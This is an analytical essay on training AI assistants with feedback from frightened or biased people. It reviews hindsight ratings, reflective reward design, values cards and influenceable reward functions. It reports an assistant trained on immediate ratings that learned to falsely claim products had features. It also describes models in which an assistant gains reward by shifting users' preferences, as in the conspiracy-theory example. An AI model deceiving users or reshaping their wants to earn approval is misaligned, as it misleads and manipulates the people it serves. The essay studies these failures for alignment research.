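Tahseen, a psychiatrist, argues that developers should assess whether the people who provide their data report their own condition reliably. Psychiatrists do this routinely. A patient who faces compulsory detention may play down symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate them. Tahseen writes that the clinician's job is "not to disbelieve, but to test the account".

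When a clinician accepts an unreliable account without testing it, psychiatrists call the error *collusion*, whether or not the patient was being honest. Tahseen applies the term to AI systems under three conditions:

- The input comes from a source whose reliability nobody has assessed.
- Training rewards agreement with that input.
- Nothing in the system checks the input against other evidence.

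The conditions apply most when developers use preference data and conversations with users to train a model to produce more of what people approve of. They apply least to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because any problem there comes from the text itself and not from rewarding agreement.

Tahseen concedes that an AI system, unlike a clinic, has no intentions and no therapeutic relationship with the user. Millions of unidentified users take the patient's place, and the people who select and label data share the clinician's role without having a professional duty to any particular person. The comparison is therefore about how the system works, not its psychology.

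In a clinic, collusion requires that the patient's account is in fact unreliable, but for an AI system, Tahseen requires only that nobody has assessed the user's account. Suppose an assistant trained on user approval believes the woman in hiding and helps her. It has no way to check her story, so all three conditions hold, but it has done the right thing. Meeting the conditions means that an error could go unnoticed, but it doesn't establish that one has occurred.

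They are more useful for the traveller, because an assistant can check his beliefs about crashes against public figures. A developer could apply the same check to training data and give less weight to ratings that reward a false accident rate. The question about the lump falls in between, because medical knowledge can show that "don't worry" is too confident but not whether this particular lump is harmless.

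Tahseen accepts that developers already have partial remedies, such as written principles, tests of preference models and monitoring after release. She objects that none of them is based on an account of when people's reports about themselves are unreliable. A constitution can require an assistant to be honest and helpful without requiring it to test a frightened user's beliefs against reality.

Tahseen proposes that clinicians help write guidelines for labelling preference data, including when labellers should prefer a reply that challenges an apparently distorted account over one that affirms it. Developers would publish the guidelines, measure how often labellers agree when using them, and compare a model's behaviour before and after training on the new labels. She acknowledges that nobody has shown that involving clinicians would make assistants safer. She also wants outside audits and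 a role for people who have experienced mental illness.

Comparing the assistant before and after training is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it could show that the guidelines don't work. Agreement between labellers would be weaker evidence, because a group of psychiatrists might all prefer a reply that questions the woman in hiding and all be wrong. A domestic violence advocate might prefer the other reply. Anyone who tests the guidelines should therefore include messages from people whose fear turned out to be accurate, and count how often the retrained assistant doubts them.

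## Training on later or more considered judgments

If ratings given in a panic reward soothing replies over honest ones, developers could collect judgments at a better time. The teacher with the lump might rate a reassuring reply differently after her appointment. Researchers have tried letting people judge with hindsight, helping them reflect first, recording the values behind a preference, and learning from people's choices instead of their written instructions. None of these experiments was designed to study frightened people, so how much each method would help the three users depends on which effects of fear it could correct.

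### Ratings given once the outcome is known

Someone who rates advice straight after receiving it is partly rating a prediction, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings encourages an assistant to raise false hopes. They compare two quantities, where U is how well things go for the user after the conversation:

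foresight value = expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given a model of the world that leaves the conversation out

An assistant can raise the foresight value by misleading the user, but it can raise the hindsight value only if the user then makes better choices.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some of them would be harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them:

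1. A simulated user asks the assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see their features.
2. The user chooses one product or none.
3. A language model works out the consequence, such as whether the television has the resolution the user wanted.
4. Knowing this, the simulated user compares the assistant's service with an alternative, and training rewards the better one.

When trained on immediate ratings, the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then had 200 people each use one of two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings.

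| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People thought almost equally well of the two assistants until they found out what they had bought, so an immediate rating could not have shown which assistant was misleading them.

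Hindsight should help most when fear makes people mispredict their feelings or overlook part of a decision. A traveller who rates travel advice after driving for nine hours will take the drive into account. A user with health anxiety who waits until bedtime to rate a tenth reassurance knows how long the relief lasted.

Training on later judgments would do little to correct exaggerated fears of rare events, because nearly everyone who drives a thousand miles arrives safely and has no reason to rate the advice to drive poorly. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. Even if 11,000 simulated users had each driven a thousand miles, the chance of a single fatal crash among them would have been only about 6%.

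For the woman in hiding, hindsight could make the training worse. In the earlier example, she had a 5% chance of being found if she did not hide, which made hiding worth five times the trouble. Suppose raters see one outcome of each choice and prefer whichever turned out better. They will prefer not hiding 95% of the time, because usually nobody comes. The Bradley-Terry model then scores not hiding higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, although hiding is the better choice. Developers could show raters every possible outcome with its probability, but then raters would again have to weigh small probabilities, which frightened people may do badly.

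Hindsight also doesn't show people what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating. A traveller who cancels can rate the drive but not the flight he missed. A simulation could supply the missing outcome, but the length of this traveller's terror can't be looked up in a list the way a television's features can. Liang and colleagues point out that an assistant has no incentive to exploit errors in the simulation by misleading the user, since nothing it says can affect those errors. But the errors still affect what the assistant learns. If nervous flyers in the simulation always calm down after take-off, training will teach the assistant to press all nervous flyers to board.

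### Reflection before rating

Developers could also help people think before they judge. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through conversation. The user names a value, such as respect, and comments on a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features of the behaviour matter to the user and suggests others to consider. The user replies, and can start again if the exchange has changed their mind.

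The system then looks for the example it is least sure about, using

uncertainty = 1 − |p(fits the value) − p(does not fit)|

and asks the user about that one. Afterwards the language model judges new behaviour on the user's behalf, with the whole conversation as its guide.

In one study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by respectful behaviour in a simple game about picking apples. It matched their later judgments 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. Both figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In another study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and the figures were 65% and 53%. A small neural network reached 79% on the car dilemmas, but it was trained on 30 of each person's judgments, while the dialogue system had only six examples.

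The suggested alternatives also led some participants to change their views. In interviews, at least five of the 21 described revising their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be. But participants judged the test cases after the dialogue, so the system may have scored well partly by predicting views it had just helped to form.

Such a dialogue could widen the traveller's attention. If the system suggests the length of the journey might matter, he may remember that driving takes two days. The dialogue could also reveal that he is ignoring probability. It would not correct a false belief about the accident rate unless the system gave him the true figure, and it would leave his dread as it was, which is right if the dread is a real burden to him.

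The dialogue averaged about 16 minutes in the first study. The user with health anxiety might spend that time going over the symptom again. The woman in hiding may not have the time, and asking her to consider how likely her former partner is to be looking for her could make her doubt a sound judgment.

### Recording the values behind a preference

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to relying on preferences at all, because a preference can reflect a value, an impulse, social pressure or an addiction, without showing which. If the traveller gives a thumbs-up to a cancelled flight, the rating looks the same whether he was panicking or had thought about it for a month. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which give values enough structure to distinguish them from other influences.

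*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) describes a method in which a chatbot interviews people about a choice and asks what they paid attention to when making it. The chatbot then writes a "values card" that lists what the person regards as part of living well and leaves out anything that was only a means to an end. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would have become wiser. These judgments form a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations.

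In one test, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion, but on reflection they cared about whether she could consult people she trusted and about her own relationship with her faith. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but not that an assistant guided by it would serve them better, which Edelman and colleagues list as an open question.

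An interview like this might remind the traveller that he wants to be someone his colleagues can count on, which fear had made him forget. But it would not correct his belief that planes are dangerous, so if he values coming home safely to his children, he will still drive. The filter could also exclude his wish to avoid four hours of terror. The terror would be a real harm, but avoiding it is not obviously part of living well, so it may never appear on his card.

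The woman in hiding wants to conceal her address only to stay safe. Her card might say that she values her child's freedom to play outside, which is true but does not help anyone judge the danger. The moral graph does protect her in one way, because it ties values to situations. It can record that caution is wise for someone whose violent former partner is looking for her, without implying that the same caution is wise for nervous flyers.

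### Learning from choices instead of instructions

People sometimes fail to get what they want because they can't put it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more from people's past choices or from their written instructions. They asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many each agent had predicted.

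| Information given to the agent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

As few as two informative earlier choices did as well as the written instructions. The gap between the two methods was small, and instructions worked better than choices for 28% of participants. Choices had the greatest advantage for people who chose inconsistently, as in Allais's puzzle, perhaps because such preferences are hard to describe. Among participants for whom the method made a difference, 56% picked the agent that suited them better, which was not significantly more than chance.

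This method may help someone who is too frightened to write clear instructions, but it does not correct any of the ways fear misleads people. The agents succeeded when they predicted people's choices, including those that are mistakes under expected utility theory. An agent that has watched the traveller cancel five flights will learn to cancel the sixth. Choices he made while calm could still be useful evidence, for example about how much he will pay to avoid a long journey.

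In the same experiment, when a person's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. So if the traveller has flown happily for years and asks tonight to cancel, the result may depend on which company's model he uses. For the woman in hiding, the agent has to follow the instruction, because she may have shared her location for years before she had a reason to stop.

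### When the assistant changes the judge

A later or more reflective judgment is most useful if the assistant has not shaped it. But an assistant that talks to a frightened person for months can change what that person fears and wants, and so influence how they later rate it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this directly. In most models of this kind, a person has one fixed reward function. In theirs, the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes any beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge events, and each state has its own reward function R_θ. An action a can change both the situation s and the person, with probability

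T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the new situation and the new cognitive state. Fear is therefore something the assistant can deepen or relieve.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100 by his own standards. It also turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. If an assistant adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, converting him yields a positive total from the third step. By Bob's original standards, the assistant should never show him conspiracy theories, but by the believer's standards it should keep showing them. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

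The traveller's case can be set up in the same way. An assistant could help him through a course for fearful flyers and then book his flights. Or it could help him arrange his life around not flying, with a job that needs no travel and holidays by train. Suppose these are his scores for each year of help, with zero for being left alone:

| Who is judging | Help with flying | Help with avoiding planes |
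|---|---|---|
| The traveller now, afraid | −6 | +3 |
| The traveller after the course | +8 | −5 |
| The traveller settled into not flying | −6 | +8 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give an assistant. The table applies them to the traveller over two years. He judges the first year by his present preferences and the second by the preferences he has developed as a result of the assistant's help.

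| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Result for the traveller | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Avoid planes (3 + 8 beats −6 + 8) | It rewards making people easier to please. |
| Final reward | The person at the end | A tie (16 each) | It permits any influence that leaves the person satisfied. |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Avoid planes | It can lock in early preferences or make a later self miserable. |
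| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Avoid planes, if his fear would have lasted | It gives up on improving on that natural course. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | It blocks welcome change. |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Avoid planes | It still permits quick manipulation, such as clickbait. |
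| Privileged reward | One state that the designer considers correct | Whatever that self prefers | The designer has to decide which self is right. |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Leave him alone | It often permits nothing. |

With these scores, the assistant recommends the course outright only if a designer has decided in advance that the traveller who can fly is the better judge. Real-time reward counts against the course because the first year is unpleasant, and would count against many treatments for fear for the same reason.

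Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary human feedback is closest to final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, and so is any attempt to correct for cognitive biases.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It permits a policy π only if every reachable self would expect to do at least as well under it as if the AI did nothing:

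EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

It picks a policy, among those that pass, that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, whose original self would veto the conspiracy theories. But it also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. The course would fail the test even if the traveller wanted to take it today, because the man who had settled into not flying would have disliked it.

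Changing the period over which training counts results does not remove the problem. A longer period can reveal the downsides of influence, as when clickbait gradually makes people lose trust in a service, but it can also give an assistant time to change someone and be rewarded for it, as with Bob. Hindsight feedback lengthens the period, so it may reduce false promises about televisions while increasing the reward for slowly changing what people want.

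Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility of helping people who change, since friends and teachers do this acceptably without a theory of which self is right. But their model cannot directly express what a person thinks about being changed, and they suggest adding this.

### Being glad afterwards

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran put such views at the centre of their approach. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), they propose that an assistant should try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may influence them. One limit is *reflective endorsement*, which they define from the person's final preference state:

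D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, and θ_T is what the person prefers at that point. D measures how dissatisfied they are when they look back, and it is high if they would prefer some readily available change to what happened. The most dissatisfaction the rule allows is ε.

Suppose the traveller takes the course. Three years later he flies to see his brother twice a year and is glad the assistant encouraged him. Now suppose the assistant helped him avoid planes instead. Three years later he has a job near home, loves long train journeys, and is glad nobody pushed him. D is close to zero in both cases, so the rule permits both and doesn't rank them.

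That may be the right answer if both lives are good for him. Thoma's view that people's desires can leave such questions open would support it. But the assistant still has to decide which life to encourage. Under this rule, it would be equally acceptable for an assistant to make it easy for someone to stay indoors for twenty years, provided the person ended up content.

Later regret is more useful evidence for a developer than later approval. If the traveller finishes the course and wishes he had never started, something has probably gone wrong. His approval would be weaker evidence that things went well, because the assistant may have led him to approve. Ratings by Claude's users fit this pattern, since they reflected regret but not the false beliefs users still held.

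Kanwal and Tran do not rely on endorsement alone, and three of their other limits bear on the traveller's choice:

- *Bounded influence* restricts how far and how fast an assistant may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline. If the baseline is leaving him alone, the course looks like a large intervention. If it is what a good therapist would do, the course looks normal.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids making people's factual errors worse. It rules out helping him avoid planes by exaggerating the danger, but not once he knows the accident rates.
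- *Empowerment under uncertainty* favours keeping a person's options open when the assistant is unsure what they want. This supports the course, because a man who can fly can still take the train.

Empowerment favours whichever of the two lives gives the traveller more options, which is a separate judgment from whether he would be glad of it. That is a reasonable default for him, but the woman in hiding may need to give up options, by closing accounts and cutting off contacts, to stay safe. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing an assistant's effects with those of no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing path involves harm such as addiction or violence.

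### Consent, disclosure and outside judges

A developer could add consent to the test. Before the course starts, the traveller could hear what it involves and agree to it on more than one day, since a frightened person will find it easier to agree to avoidance. The agreement could let him stop whenever he likes. Consent would leave the choice with him instead of the assistant, though it would not show which life is better for him.

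It works less well for changes that nobody planned. An assistant might suggest a train each time he hesitates, until after two years he no longer considers flying. Disclosure would help. The assistant could tell him it has suggested trains for his last six trips and ask whether he wants it to continue. Developers could also tell people about an influence, then check whether it still works and whether people still accept it. A course for fearful flyers should pass this test, because the people taking it already know what it is for. But disclosure has limits. Cheng and colleagues found replies just as persuasive when people thought an AI had written them.

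The remaining option is to rely on a judge whom the assistant did not shape. This could be the traveller before he used the assistant, but he had not yet tried either life. It could also be the person he would have become without it, as in the natural shifts objective, but nobody can interview that person. Judgments formed without an assistant's influence can also be unsound. News coverage of crashes would have shaped the traveller anyway, and the woman's former partner may have spent years telling her that she imagines things.

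Developers could get better evidence by asking both people who took the fear-of-flying course and people who settled into not flying to compare the two lives. If many of those who don't fly wished they had taken the course, and few of those who took it regretted it, that would be a reason to recommend it. If each group preferred its own life, developers would learn that people mostly approve of whichever life they ended up with.

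### Who decides which feedback to correct

A developer who gives more weight to calm or later judgments gives less to frightened ones. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers should correct for biases in feedback at all. Correction seems to require a model in which a bias hides people's "true" values, and they question whether those values "correspond to anything real in the world". They also ask whether corrections could remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse them to get rid of inconvenient views.

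Suppose a type of aircraft develops a fault, and nervous passengers ask an airline's assistant to move them to other planes. They give poor ratings to replies that tell them not to worry. If the developer treats fear of flying as a distortion, it will discount these ratings even though they contain a valid warning. The airline would also have a commercial reason to leave this correction in place, and could describe it as protecting anxious customers.

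The risk is smaller when a developer discounts a rating because it rewarded a false accident rate, since the passengers could dispute the evidence. Discounting a rating because the person was afraid requires only labeling them as fearful, and that label would also fit the woman in hiding. A developer could limit the risk by keeping the original ratings, publishing the rule for discounting them, and letting outsiders check how often the rule discounted ratings from people whose fears later proved accurate.
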